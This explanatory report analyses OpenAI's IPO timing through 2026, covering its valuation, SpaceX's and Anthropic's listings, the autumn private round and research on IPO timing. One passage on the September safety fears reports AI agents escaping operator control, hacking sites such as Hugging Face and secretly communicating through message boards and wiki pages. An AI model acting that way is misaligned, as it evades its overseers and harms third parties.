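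Rolfes thought OpenAI's reasons for listing before Anthropic were "compelling", yet he recommended that investors hold less of its stock than they otherwise would. The two views are consistent, since a sale can suit the company and not the buyer. He said he would take a neutral view if the S-1 showed any two of these:

- a gross margin above 40%, compared with 33% in his note
- existing business customers increasing their total spending by more than 30% a year
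- more than half of revenue coming from businesses and software developers
- computing commitments below $400 billion, with clear ways to get out of them

Other sceptics thought public investors might not tolerate OpenAI's losses. Nolan pointed out that Amazon, Uber and Spotify had all lost money for years after listing, but that the office rental company WeWork had to withdraw its IPO once investors saw how unprofitable it was. Amazon is a weak precedent because, as Fortune had noted in January, it was not burning billions of dollars a year when it listed. On 4 June, Carvão (2026) wrote in *Making Sense Of The AI IPO Tsunami Heading For Wall Street* that private investors had set the AI companies' prices until then, and that public investors would be the first to price them using published accounts.

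CNBC argued in a June article, quoted in The Week's *Who will win the AI IPO race between SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI?*, that cheap models from Chinese developers and smaller Western ones might undermine OpenAI's valuation before it listed. That gave OpenAI another reason to sell shares early, but it also gave investors a reason to wait and see whether customers would keep paying OpenAI's prices.

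The chief executive of Databricks called 2026 "a terrible year to go public", Semafor reported on 9 June. He meant that giant offerings might crowd out companies like his own, so the remark doesn't necessarily apply to OpenAI. Later that month David Faber of CNBC questioned whether OpenAI had ever been in a hurry. He said many investors had taken a 2026 listing for granted without much evidence that this was the company's timetable (Richmond, 2026, *OpenAI IPO May Not Be Coming Anytime Soon, Veteran Journalist Says*). Faber had a point about OpenAI's public statements, but investors had some basis for the assumption, because several news organisations had reported a 2026 target from unnamed sources.

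## Why did OpenAI not list in September?

OpenAI appears to have moved away from a September listing by late June, when its advisers were worried about the price its shares would sell for. Altman did not publicly give AI safety as the reason for waiting until 11 September, when it was already too late to list that month.

### The June reports

On 10 June, two days after OpenAI announced its filing, Altman told staff that he expected the company to go public "within the next year", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO Tells Staff to Expect IPO ‘Within the Next Year’* (2026). On 25 June the New York Times reported that OpenAI was leaning towards listing in 2027. According to iFeng's *利空突袭，万亿巨头，突然跳水！啥情况？* (2026), a Chinese account of the article, its sources were three people involved in preparing the listing, who said that the company had hired banks and law firms with the aim of listing in the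 third or fourth quarter of 2026.

Altman had asked OpenAI's advisers to find a way to list at a valuation of $1 trillion. According to Quartz (2026), they told him that OpenAI could either wait until 2027 and aim for $1 trillion or list sooner and accept less. Altman told them that anything below $1 trillion was a nonstarter.

The advisers were cautious because SpaceX's shares had fallen sharply from their peak after its listing in June, and technology shares in general were volatile. Bloomberg gave the same reason that day, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Weighs Delay of IPO as Tech Stock Volatility Rattles Advisers* (2026). The advisers also warned that individual investors would probably not be very keen on OpenAI's shares.

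That warning seems to conflict with Friar's talk in April of strong demand from individuals, but individuals had bought only about $3 billion of shares in March. If OpenAI had raised $60 billion in an IPO and reserved a fifth of it for them, they would have had to buy $12 billion. The advisers were also partly guessing. *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) cites a CNBC report that OpenAI had not yet held any pre-IPO meetings with investors. Such meetings are for large investors anyway, not individuals.

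### Was $1 trillion worth waiting for?

$1 trillion is $148 billion, or 17%, more than OpenAI's post-money valuation of $852 billion in the March round. Quartz puts the difference at nearly $270 billion because it uses the pre-money valuation of $730 billion.

A 17% higher price seems a small reward to OpenAI's existing owners for waiting up to a year. If the company raised $60 billion and was worth $1 trillion afterwards, the new shareholders would own 6% of it. If it was worth $852 billion, they would own 7%.

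Waiting makes more sense if OpenAI would have had to accept a valuation much lower than $852 billion. At Anthropic's May multiple of 20.5 times annualised revenue, OpenAI would have been worth at most $677 billion. An IPO that left the company worth $600 billion would have given the new shareholders 10% of it. Investors from the March round would have had a paper loss of more than a third, three to six months after paying.

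OpenAI could also expect its revenue to grow. At the same multiple of revenue as Anthropic, it needed annualised revenue of about $49 billion to be worth $1 trillion, and it reached almost exactly that by the end of September. Altman's target was therefore less far-fetched than it looked in June. But the target still depended on investors paying the same multiple later, and they usually pay less once growth slows, as OpenAI's growth did in October.

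The 2026 target had surprised some OpenAI employees, who thought the company's finances weren't solid enough, according to iFeng. Quartz reports that in 2025 OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion, total costs and expenses of $34 billion, and a net loss of $38.5 billion. Costs exceeded revenue by about $21 billion, so roughly $17.5 billion of the loss came from something else, which OpenAI would have to explain in its S-1.

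Friar's reasons for preferring 2027 also still applied. Before the Musk trial ended, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI IPO Delay To 2027?* had listed the lawsuit as another reason to wait, but the dismissal in May largely removed that reason.

OpenAI announced no delay in June and kept to its statement that a listing might "be a while". Faber expressed doubts about a 2026 date in reply to the Times report, as Richmond describes. Bloomberg reported on 26 June that OpenAI might now list after Anthropic. In May several commentators had treated that possibility as a reason for OpenAI to hurry.

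### SpaceX's listing as a test

SpaceX's IPO gave OpenAI's advisers their best evidence of how public investors would respond to a very large listing. SpaceX sold 555,555,555 shares at $135 each, raising $75 billion, according to its *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). The banks had an option to buy another 83,333,333 shares at the same price. Later reports put the total at more than $85 billion, so the banks must have used most or all of that option.

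The first-day price below comes from HNGN's *SpaceX rose 19% in its Nasdaq debut* (2026), the next two from Quartz, and the last from The Straits Times' *SpaceX shares slide below IPO price* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | SpaceX share price | Compared with the offer price |
|---|---|---|
| 11 June, offer price | $135 | — |
| 12 June, first close | $161.11 | 19% higher |
| About a week before 25 June, peak | $202 | 50% higher |
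| 25 June | $153 | 13% higher |
| 15 July | $134 | 1% lower |

On the day of the Times report, SpaceX's shares were 24% below their peak, but anyone who had bought them in the IPO at $135 and kept them still had a profit. The fall didn't affect the money SpaceX had already raised. The losses fell on people who had bought in the first days of trading. They probably included many individuals who couldn't get shares in the IPO, which may be why the advisers worried about individuals in particular.

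SpaceX's shares first fell below the offer price on 15 July. The Straits Times attributes the fall to profit-taking, doubts about SpaceX's valuation, and unease about the $25 billion it had raised by selling bonds. A day later, ABC News' *Why has SpaceX stock continued to fall?* (2026) put the shares 40% below their peak. The prices in the table show a fall of only 34%, so either the shares dropped by about another tenth on 16 July or ABC News measured from a higher price reached during trading. The fall made the caution of OpenAI's advisers in June look sensible, though they couldn't have known it would happen.

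SpaceX was still an imperfect guide to what OpenAI could expect. It builds rockets and runs a satellite internet service as well as an AI business, and its bond sale had nothing to do with OpenAI. It had also sold only about 4% of its shares at first. With so few shares available, fairly little buying or selling can move the price a long way, so both the jump to $202 and the fall from it may have exaggerated how much investors had changed their minds.

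### SoftBank's shares

SoftBank's shares fell 13% on 26 June, the first trading day in Tokyo after the report. It was their biggest one-day fall since August 2024, according to 杨's *OpenAI推迟IPO重创软银*. At one point the company had lost ¥5.6 trillion (roughly $35 billion) of its market value, iFeng reported.

SoftBank's investors had reason to care about when OpenAI would list, because SoftBank still had to repay its bridge loan and owns stakes in hundreds of unlisted companies, which outsiders find hard to value. Hiroki Takei, a strategist at the Japanese bank Resona Holdings, told 杨 that a public price for OpenAI would make SoftBank's whole portfolio easier to assess. That might narrow the gap between SoftBank's market value and the value of its holdings.

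Even so, the reported delay probably caused less than a third of the $35 billion fall. At the March valuation, a 13% stake in OpenAI was worth about $111 billion. If investors want a return of 10% a year, waiting one more year for that money makes the stake worth about $10 billion less to them.

Comparing SoftBank with other Japanese technology shares gives a similar answer. Worries about AI companies' valuations and profits were pushing down technology shares across Asia that day. The Nikkei, Japan's main share index, fell more than 4%, and Advantest, which makes chip-testing equipment, and the memory-chip maker Kioxia each fell more than 9%, according to Sina Finance's *AI相关交易持续震荡，软银集团股价大跌* (2026). SoftBank fell about four percentage points further than those two, a difference also worth roughly $10 billion. Both estimates are rough, and neither allows for investors who took the report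 as a sign that OpenAI was in trouble.

Shares in Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, the banks leading OpenAI's offering, also slipped. Brian White, a technology banker at Piper Sandler, said other software companies were waiting for OpenAI and Anthropic to go public first, according to Morningstar's *What Happens if OpenAI Delays Its IPO to 2027?*.

### Altman's interview with Fortune

On 11 September Altman told Fortune's editor-in-chief, Alyson Shontell, that "right now would be an ill-advised moment to go public", given "everything happening with safety". She asked whether he was ruling out 2026 in favour of 2027. "I would say not 2026," he replied. Fortune published the remarks the next day in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026). *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) describes them as the first on-the-record confirmation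 that OpenAI would not list in 2026.

Altman said OpenAI had a lot to do on safety and alignment (making AI systems reliably act as people intend), and on how the industry and governments could work together. He was "happy to be able to do that as a private company" (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*). He also said that OpenAI sometimes had to make decisions that were not obviously good for its business or shareholders.

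The interview came at the end of an alarming week for the industry. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, announced that he was leaving the company and the industry. He wrote that the people building AI believed "it could kill us all by the end of the decade" and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had also repeatedly escaped their operators' control. According to Ma, swarms of them had hacked websites including Hugging Face, where developers share AI models, and had secretly communicated through message boards and disused wiki pages.

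Altman told staff that week that OpenAI was considering slowing its most advanced work, Bloomberg reported. He also suggested in an interview with Fortune that the leading AI companies might soon announce a pact to slow development. The day after the interview, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly and promised independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access inside Anthropic.

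### Safety or the share price?

OpenAI had already missed the deadline for a September listing when Coxon resigned. To list by the end of the month, it would have had to publish its S-1 by about 1 September, a week before the resignation. The safety fears of that week therefore cannot explain the delay. The reasons reported in June explain it better, unless earlier safety incidents had already changed the company's plans.

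Similarly, Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*, counts three explanations for a 2027 listing: the valuation, the company's readiness and, most recently, safety. She concludes that the delay was not news in September, but adds that this doesn't make the safety explanation untrue. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, calls the safety fears "deeply valid" but wonders whether it is easier to talk about a future apocalypse than about present concerns.

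Altman answered that OpenAI had long said it was in no hurry. Its June announcement, which mentioned the advantages of staying private, supports him. He may also have raised safety with staff before the Times report. According to Developments Today's *OpenAI's IPO Timeline Shifts*, in his message about listing "within the next year" he presented waiting as caution about self-improving AI, meaning AI that helps build more capable versions of itself. Developments Today is an obscure website, so this is weak evidence, but if it is right, Altman already had the safety reason in mind before the market turned.

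OpenAI's September pause in training its strongest models is better evidence that its stated reason for delaying the IPO was real. OpenAI says it lost ground to competitors because of the pause, and a company that only wanted an excuse would not need to accept that loss. However, the account of the pause is OpenAI's own, and the company could have paused training without postponing its IPO.

OpenAI's business was also doing better in September than in June. On 8 September Friar told a Goldman Sachs conference that annualised revenue had grown 20% from June to July, and revenue from business customers 32%, Estrada reports. If OpenAI had cared only about its share price, this growth would have been a reason to reconsider listing in late 2026. It still had time to publish an S-1 and list by December. But markets remained unsettled because the war in Iran had escalated again, pushing up oil prices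 and inflation forecasts. Anthropic faced the same markets and the same fears about AI, but continued to prepare its own listing.

OpenAI was also sounding out private investors about another round that month. This fits Altman's remark that "we don't feel pressure" to go public, since the company hoped to raise money without a listing. It also means that the safety fears had stopped him from listing but not from seeking private money. He could have had a good reason to prefer private investors, who can agree in confidence to buy shares in a company that may slow its research at any time. A public company would have to explain each pause to the market as its share price moved.

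Both explanations can be true. Price and readiness probably ruled out a September listing, and safety may then have helped Altman decide against listing later in 2026. The explanations also overlap, because the events of September gave investors more reason to doubt a $1 trillion valuation. A company that might pause its most advanced work can't easily forecast its revenue, and new rules on AI could raise its costs. Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would list when the business was ready and the moment was right for society. He has not said whether he would have listed in late 2026 if investors had accepted a $1 trillion valuation.

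## What happened when OpenAI went back to private investors?

In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI asked private investors for $30 billion, about a quarter of what it had raised in March. By early December it had secured about $11 billion, after cutting the price and the target and then extending the deadline.

| Date in 2026 | Sum sought | Valuation | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15–16 September | Not reported | $1.2 trillion offered, at least $1.5 trillion wanted | Newspapers reported early talks |
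| Late September to mid-October | $30 billion | At least $1.4 trillion | OpenAI pitched the round |
| 22 October | Up to $30 billion | $1.25 trillion | OpenAI cut the price |
| 30 October | About $20 billion | $1.25 trillion | OpenAI cut the target |
| 6 November | About $20 billion | $1.25 trillion | First close at $11 billion |
| 1 December | Up to $20 billion | $1.25 trillion | OpenAI had extended the deadline |

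### From $1.5 trillion to $1.25 trillion

*OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report of 15 September that investors approached OpenAI first. They proposed a valuation of about $1.2 trillion, 41% above the March figure. The New York Times reported the next day that OpenAI thought it was worth at least $1.5 trillion because of its latest models and growing demand for Codex. One person told Bloomberg that the extra money could let OpenAI delay its listing by one or two quarters. That is plausible, since OpenAI expects to burn about $10 billion a quarter in 2027.

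OpenAI then sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Some investors objected to the valuation, and news emerged on 22 October that OpenAI had lowered it to $1.25 trillion, not counting the new money (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*).

The investors had a good reason to object. In late September, many people believed that OpenAI's annualised revenue was close to $70 billion. A valuation of $1.4 trillion was 20 times that, about the same multiple that investors had paid for Anthropic in May. On 8 October, it emerged that the figure was almost $50 billion, which made the asking price 28 times revenue. OpenAI cut its price by 11%, but revenue was 29% lower than people had believed. At a multiple of 20, the company would have been worth $1 trillion.

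The new price was still slightly higher than the $1.2 trillion that investors had proposed in September. Nobody reported how much those investors were willing to put in at $1.2 trillion, and early talks often end without a deal. But if the offer was serious, OpenAI missed a chance to raise money before market conditions got worse, because it held out for more.

The Nasdaq Composite fell 7.8% between its record close on 6 October and 30 October, OpenAI's deadline for commitments. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell 12% on 29 October after it reported results, and the Nasdaq fell 2.9% the next day. Some investors reduced their commitments to OpenAI, and the company cut its target to about $20 billion, according to *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026).

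### Who invested and who held back

OpenAI reached a first close on 6 November, taking in $11 billion in initial commitments while keeping the round open for more. Two investors said SoftBank and MGX took part, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). The Financial Times also expected money from the investment firm Coatue and three venture capital firms, Founders Fund, Sequoia Capital and Andreessen Horowitz.

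Investors from the United Arab Emirates, including MGX, would probably be the largest backers. The deal would give OpenAI an option to lease new computing capacity in the region. Amazon's investment in March also came with a computing deal, but an option commits OpenAI to less because the company can decline to use it.

The Financial Times did not name the investors who cut back. BlackRock, the world's largest fund manager, had been in talks with OpenAI, but it was not on the newspaper's December list of expected participants. That doesn't prove BlackRock withdrew, because it may never have promised anything.

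CNBC reported a higher total of $15 billion, according to a 12 November post that 24/7 Wall St. reproduced in *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). CNBC may have counted promises made after the first close. On 1 December, the Financial Times still put the secured sum at about $11 billion, based on six people familiar with the fundraising.

OpenAI had planned to let wealthy individuals buy shares later at the same price. According to Faisal, one financial adviser told the Financial Times that none of their wealthy clients had shown interest, and that completing the round had taken "lots of arm twisting" with existing investors. *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* (Kitson, 2026) attributes the remark about clients to several advisers, but the other summaries mention only one. One adviser's clients are a small sample, but the remark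 fits the warning about individual investors that OpenAI's own advisers gave in June.

The remark about arm twisting also makes the $11 billion weaker evidence that OpenAI is worth $1.25 trillion. An existing shareholder may invest more even if it thinks the price is too high, because a failed round would reduce the value of the shares it already owns. SoftBank could lose far more this way than it would put into a $20 billion round.

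Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* that investors were also frustrated by how little OpenAI disclosed about its finances and worried about how fast it was spending. Kitson adds that some backers resented OpenAI's attempt to present the lower valuation as a benefit. It did benefit new investors, whose money bought 12% more of the company than it would have at $1.4 trillion, but it was less favorable to existing shareholders.

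OpenAI replied that it now has 1.2 billion weekly users, up from 900 million in March, and that it expects revenue to triple in 2027.

### Anthropic's listing

OpenAI and Anthropic draw on similar investors, so OpenAI wanted to finish its round before Anthropic listed, but it failed to. Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October, four days before OpenAI's deadline, so investors could study Anthropic's audited accounts while deciding whether to invest in OpenAI.

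On 18 November Anthropic set its offer price at $83 a share, above the target range of $70 to $78 it had set earlier that month, according to Compton (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, blowing past target range*. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) puts the resulting valuation at about $1.5 trillion on a fully diluted basis, which includes shares that staff and others have a right to receive later. The target range had implied $1.27 trillion to $1.41 trillion, and some investors had expected about $2 trillion before sentiment cooled in October.

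Reports of how much Anthropic raised range from $81 billion to more than $100 billion because they count different sales. The figures below come from Anthropic (2026), and the split between the first two rows is calculated from the offer price.

| Part of the sale | Shares | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Base offering | 980 million | $81.3 billion |
| Extra shares bought by the banks | 147 million | $12.2 billion |
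| Private sale to seven technology companies | 313 million | $26.0 billion |
| Total | 1,440 million | $119.5 billion |

As at SpaceX, the banks had an option to buy extra shares and used all of it. The private sale took place at the same time and price as the IPO but was not part of it. The buyers were Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD, the memory-chip maker Micron and a subsidiary of TSMC, which manufactures most advanced AI chips. Existing shareholders sold about $2 billion of the stock, so Anthropic received about $117.6 billion before fees. That is close to the $122 billion that investors promised OpenAI in March, but OpenAI had to wait months for much of its money.

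Trading began on 19 November at $111.50, and the shares closed that day at $97.17, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). That was a 13% fall from the opening price. But the close was still 17% above the offer price, on a day when US share indexes hit seven-month lows, as Stan (2026) noted in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. Fortune reported that the shares fell below the $83 offer price within a week. By 4 December they were about 45% above it, at roughly $120.

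### What Anthropic's share price meant for OpenAI

An investor in both companies told the Financial Times that "the biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO is OpenAI", Landymore reports. The argument is that Anthropic's valuation limited what OpenAI could ask for. Anthropic had about 70% more revenue than OpenAI in the third quarter and a far smaller loss. By that reasoning, $1.25 trillion was a lot to ask for OpenAI when public investors valued Anthropic at only $1.5 trillion.

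A rough calculation supports this. At $1.5 trillion, Anthropic was worth about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. At the same multiple, OpenAI would have been worth about $880 billion, barely more than in March. This comparison slightly undervalues OpenAI because only Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners as revenue. But OpenAI's losses are a reason to value it lower, and some investors think the two companies should not be valued in the same way.

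Anthropic's shares then rose to 45% above the offer price, which valued the company at about $2.2 trillion, more than investors had hoped for before October. With that figure, the same calculation gives OpenAI a value of about $1.28 trillion, slightly above its asking price, whereas about two weeks earlier it had made OpenAI look overpriced.

The December price is not a settled valuation, however. The IPO covered only about 6% of Anthropic's shares, so the price may swing as widely as SpaceX's did. A share price that falls below $83 and then reaches $120 within days could fall again just as quickly.

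Demand for AI shares had survived the October sell-off. OpenAI was still about $9 billion short of its target, less than 8% of what Anthropic raised. Some investors may have turned OpenAI down to save cash for Anthropic's offering, but a general shortage of money can't explain why they chose Anthropic. Anthropic's accounts were public, its losses were small, and buyers could usually sell their shares the next day. OpenAI's new investors would have to wait for a listing, and probably for several months after it.

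The Financial Times thought it was too early to say that OpenAI had missed its chance to lead the industry, according to The News International's *OpenAI’s struggles come to the surface* (2026). The newspaper suspected that OpenAI feared becoming "the Lyft to an Uber", permanently in second place.

### Why $20 billion was harder to raise than $122 billion

In the autumn OpenAI wanted about a sixth as much money as in March, at a valuation 47% higher ($1.25 trillion compared with $852 billion). The higher valuation is only part of the explanation, because revenue had grown faster. OpenAI was asking investors to pay 25 times annualised revenue, down from more than 35 times in March. But by early November investors had become less enthusiastic about AI companies in general, Reuters reported. OpenAI's annualised revenue also stayed at about $50 billion through October and November, after growing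 70% in the third quarter.

The choice of investors probably mattered more. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank promised $110 billion of the March round, and everyone else, including Microsoft, put in $12 billion. The first close in the autumn brought in $11 billion, some of it from SoftBank. Investors without a large supply contract therefore seem to have been almost as willing to buy as in March, but this time OpenAI had no supplier ready to commit tens of billions.

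The Financial Times did not name Amazon or Nvidia among the investors it expected to take part. Nvidia and Microsoft instead helped buy the $26 billion of Anthropic shares sold privately in November, more than twice what OpenAI had secured. Both had already committed a great deal to OpenAI and may not have wanted more of its stock.

OpenAI's decision not to cut the price again is harder to explain. Selling $20 billion of shares would give the new investors about 1.6% of the company at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, or 2.3% at March's valuation of $852 billion. The existing owners would give up an extra 0.7% of the company at the lower valuation, which is a small sacrifice if it would fill the round.

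But a lower price would have reduced the value of employees' shares and the profit SoftBank could report on its stake. It would also have given public investors a lower starting point for valuing OpenAI in an IPO. Altman had told his advisers in June that a listing below $1 trillion was a nonstarter, so he had reason to keep the private price well above that.

OpenAI may also not have needed the money enough to accept worse terms. People familiar with the deal told CNBC that the company was pitching the round as an "opportunistic" bridge to an IPO, and a company with $130 billion can wait. That description fits September, when investors made the first approach, better than November, when OpenAI pressed its shareholders and extended the deadline. If the company didn't much mind how the round ended, it could have stopped at $11 billion.

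### A listing in the first half of 2027

Friar told staff in August that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", according to CNBC. The Financial Times report of 1 December narrowed that to the first half of the year, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) calls this a delay. Kitson attributes the delay to Anthropic's IPO. But Altman had ruled out 2026 more than two months before Anthropic's shares began trading, so that IPO can't have caused the move from 2026 to 2027 and could at most have influenced the choice of date within 2027.

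The listing date affects what investors will learn before they buy. OpenAI could use its third-quarter accounts in an S-1 only until about the middle of February. To list after that, it would need audited accounts for all of 2026, which would include the $45 billion it expects to burn this year. Those accounts would be public and would give private investors who complain about a lack of information much of what they want.

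That gives them a reason not to buy now. Two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to list at a valuation below $1.25 trillion unless the mood towards AI improved, Faisal reports. Someone who expects this can skip the private round, read the S-1 in the spring and buy the shares more cheaply in the IPO. An investor who joins the round and wants a 10% return in a year needs OpenAI to be worth about $1.38 trillion by the end of 2027.

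As of 5 December, OpenAI had not announced a final close or a lower price, and its S-1 was still confidential.

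## What does research on IPO timing say about listing while prices are high?

Several commentators thought in May 2026 that OpenAI wanted to sell shares before prices fell, a strategy economists call market timing. Research shows that companies tend to list when prices are high, and that buyers of newly listed shares have on average done worse than the market. But the worst returns came from companies much smaller than OpenAI, and economists disagree about whether a wave of IPOs means that shares are overpriced.

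### How buyers of new shares have fared

Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, compiled much of the evidence. In *The Long-run Performance of Initial Public Offerings*, Ritter (1991) studied 1,526 companies that listed between 1975 and 1984 (the sample is now online as *Jay Ritter's 1975-1984 IPO Database*, 2016). He measured returns from the closing price on the first day, because most investors can't buy at the offer price. Over the next three years, the new companies did substantially worse than similar companies that had listed earlier, and those that listed in years with many IPOs did worst. Ritter thought investors were sometimes too optimistic about young, growing companies, which took advantage by going public at those times.

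Loughran and Ritter (1995), in *The New Issues Puzzle*, studied companies that sold shares between 1970 and 1990, either in an IPO or later. Buyers of newly listed companies earned only 5% a year over five years. To end up with the same amount of money, an investor had to put 44% more into companies that had sold shares than into companies of the same size that had not.

The size of the shortfall depends heavily on how researchers measure it. In *The Really Long-Run Performance of Initial Public Offerings*, Gompers and Lerner (2001) examined 3,661 IPOs from 1935 to 1972, before most of the period Ritter had studied. They found some underperformance when they assumed that investors bought and held the shares, but none when they added up the gaps between the shares' returns and the market's.

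For example, a share might rise 50% one year and fall 50% the next while the market stays flat. The differences between its yearly returns and the market's add up to zero, but an investor who put in $100 at the start has $75 left.

Gompers and Lerner also found that IPOs returned as much as the market when they gave every calendar month equal weight. That method counts a month after a handful of IPOs as much as a month after hundreds. If the losses come mainly after busy years, as Ritter found, the method will understate them.

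The measured underperformance also depends on the choice of comparison companies. Loughran and Ritter excluded from their comparison group companies that had been listed for less than five years, many of which were small and had very low returns. A replication note on Ritter's website, *Uniformly Least Powerful Tests of Market Efficiency* (2005), calls this a major reason why the 1995 paper found more underperformance. In a survey of the field, Ritter (2003) described the long-run result as "contentious".

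### Larger companies have done better

The figures below come from Ritter (2025), in *Initial Public Offerings*, which covers IPOs from 1980 to 2023. They are average three-year returns from the first day's close, minus the return on the market or on companies of similar size and valuation. Sales are for the year before the IPO, in 2024 dollars.

| Companies | Number | Against the market | Against similar companies |
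|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9,181 | −20.2 points | −8.8 points |
| Sales below $100 million | 5,168 | −33.7 points | −17.6 points |
| Sales above $100 million | 4,013 | −2.8 points | +2.7 points |
| Sales of $1 billion or more | 835 | −1.8 points | +0.1 points |
| Unprofitable, sales above $100 million | 1,011 | −2.3 points | −5.8 points |
| Unprofitable technology companies, sales above $100 million, excluding 1999–2000 | 417 | +11.1 points | +15.7 points |

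Small companies account for most of the shortfall, which almost vanishes among companies with sales of at least $1 billion. Ritter told Fortune in January 2026 that sales predict a company's later success much better than profitability does.

The last row, which looks encouraging for OpenAI, leaves out 1999 and 2000, the dot-com bubble years most relevant to anyone worried about buying at the top of a boom. Of the 1,011 large unprofitable companies, 93 listed in those two years. Ritter's averages imply that these 93 lost about 36% over three years, roughly 13 percentage points worse than the market. They come from all industries, not only technology.

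Currency's *Mind the expectation gap* (2026), a column on Ritter's data, reports that only 14 of 4,110 large IPOs valued the company at more than 40 times its sales. Twelve of the 14 trailed the market over the next three years. The average shortfall was 15.4%, according to an interview with Ritter in Schwab's *Are Initial Public Offerings (IPOs) Worth It?* (2026). Large companies with lower multiples beat the market on average.

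Ritter divides a company's value by its sales over the previous twelve months, not by annualised revenue. If OpenAI had sold $60 billion of shares in September at its March valuation of $852 billion, it would have been worth $912 billion, or about 45 times its previous twelve months' sales. This assumes that 60% of its 2025 revenue came in the second half of the year. A $60 billion sale early in 2027 at $1.25 trillion would value it at about 37 times its expected 2026 sales. Waiting might therefore give buyers a better deal even at a higher price. But 14 companies are too few to show that 40 times sales is a dividing line, and some probably listed in the same boom, so their results are not independent.

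### Few listings resemble OpenAI's

Recent work on the largest listings covers even fewer companies. *Anthropic Just Finished Its First Day as a Public Company* (Phillips, 2026) looks at six of the biggest technology IPOs since 2012: Facebook, Alibaba, Uber, Snowflake, Rivian and Arm. Six months after listing, all except Arm were below their first-day close and had done worse than the S&P 500. Three lost more than half their value within a year. Facebook was one of the five that fell but later became one of the world's most valuable companies, so six-month results may be a poor guide to the long run. Ritter's data can't add much here because he leaves out foreign companies that list through depositary receipts, as Alibaba and Arm did.

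The Swedish article *Tre AI-bolag slår 45 år av börsnoteringar* (Colliander, 2026) describes a chart comparing the combined value of SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI, $5.2 trillion, with the $4.1 trillion that all 3,365 US technology companies that listed from 1980 to 2025 were worth on their first days of trading. The chart exaggerates the contrast because the older values are not adjusted for inflation. Still, the average technology company that listed in 2025 was worth about $8 billion (Ritter, 2026, *Initial Public Offerings*), less than a hundredth of OpenAI's March valuation.

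Investors in large companies can also get poor returns. Huang and Ritter's *The Puzzle of Frequent and Large Issues of Debt and Equity* examines companies that had made at least three large sales of shares or debt in three years. Over the following year, their shares returned 0.63% a month less than a standard model predicted, or about 7.5% over the year. The calculation gives bigger companies more weight, so small ones can't explain the result. OpenAI also raises large sums often, but it has done so privately, so the finding applies to it only loosely.

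### Why companies list in waves

The number of companies going public in the United States fell from 845 in 1996 to 87 in 2002. In *Why does IPO volume fluctuate so much?*, Lowry (2003) tested three explanations for such swings: changes in companies' need for capital, in investors' optimism, and in buyers' worry that sellers are hiding problems. She compared the number of IPOs with measures of each, for the whole market and by industry. The need for capital and investors' optimism had large effects, and worry about hidden problems had a smaller one.

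Pástor and Veronesi (2005), in *Rational IPO Waves*, showed that waves of IPOs can occur even if shares always sell at a fair price. They objected that the usual explanation requires a company's owners to notice when the market is too high while the investors buying the shares do not. In their model, an inventor with a patent can list at any time before it expires. Listing brings in the company's market value, minus the banks' fee and the capital needed to start production. The inventor would list at once if market conditions never changed, but because they do, waiting can be more profitable.

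Three changes can persuade many waiting inventors to list together:

- Investors accept lower returns, so they pay more for the same future profits.
- Investors expect higher profits across the economy.
- Investors become less certain how profitable new companies will be.

Uncertainty about a company's future profits can raise the fair price of its shares. Suppose profits will either stay flat or grow 40% a year, with equal probability. After five years they will average 3.2 times today's level. If they were certain to grow 20% a year, the average of the two rates, they would reach only 2.5 times today's level. Pástor and Veronesi suggest that such uncertainty rises during technological revolutions, so their argument is relevant to AI companies.

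Pástor and Veronesi tested their model on US data from 1960 to 2002. IPOs became more common after share prices rose, but not simply because prices were high compared with companies' book values. Waves of IPOs tended to be followed by weak market returns. The model predicts this too, without assuming that anyone made a mistake, because investors who accept lower returns will usually get them. The model does not explain Ritter's 1991 finding that newly listed companies did worse than similar older ones. Pástor and Veronesi say their results do not disprove the theory that companies list when their shares are overpriced.

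Their model also fits OpenAI imperfectly. In the model, inventors and investors have the same information, whereas OpenAI's managers know the company's costs and outsiders have not yet seen its S-1. The inventors can't start production until they list, but OpenAI has raised well over $100 billion privately.

Baker and Wurgler's *Market Timing and Capital Structure* (2002) tested whether market timing has a lasting effect on companies' debt. It studied 2,839 US companies that had gone public between 1968 and 1998. For each company, it averaged past valuations, giving more weight to the years when the company had raised more money. Companies that had raised money at high valuations had less debt, because they had sold shares instead of borrowing. This effect took well over ten years to fade by half. Huang and Ritter's *Testing Theories of Capital Structure and Estimating the Speed of Adjustment*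 (2009) also found that timing mattered, but that companies moved back towards their preferred level of debt at a moderate speed.

Baker and Wurgler cite a 2001 survey in which two thirds of finance chiefs said that the under- or overvaluation of their stock was an important consideration in issuing shares. But most of those companies could borrow instead. Borrowing is expensive for OpenAI, so it would probably have to sell a lot of shares whatever their price.

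### What waiting could gain or cost OpenAI's owners

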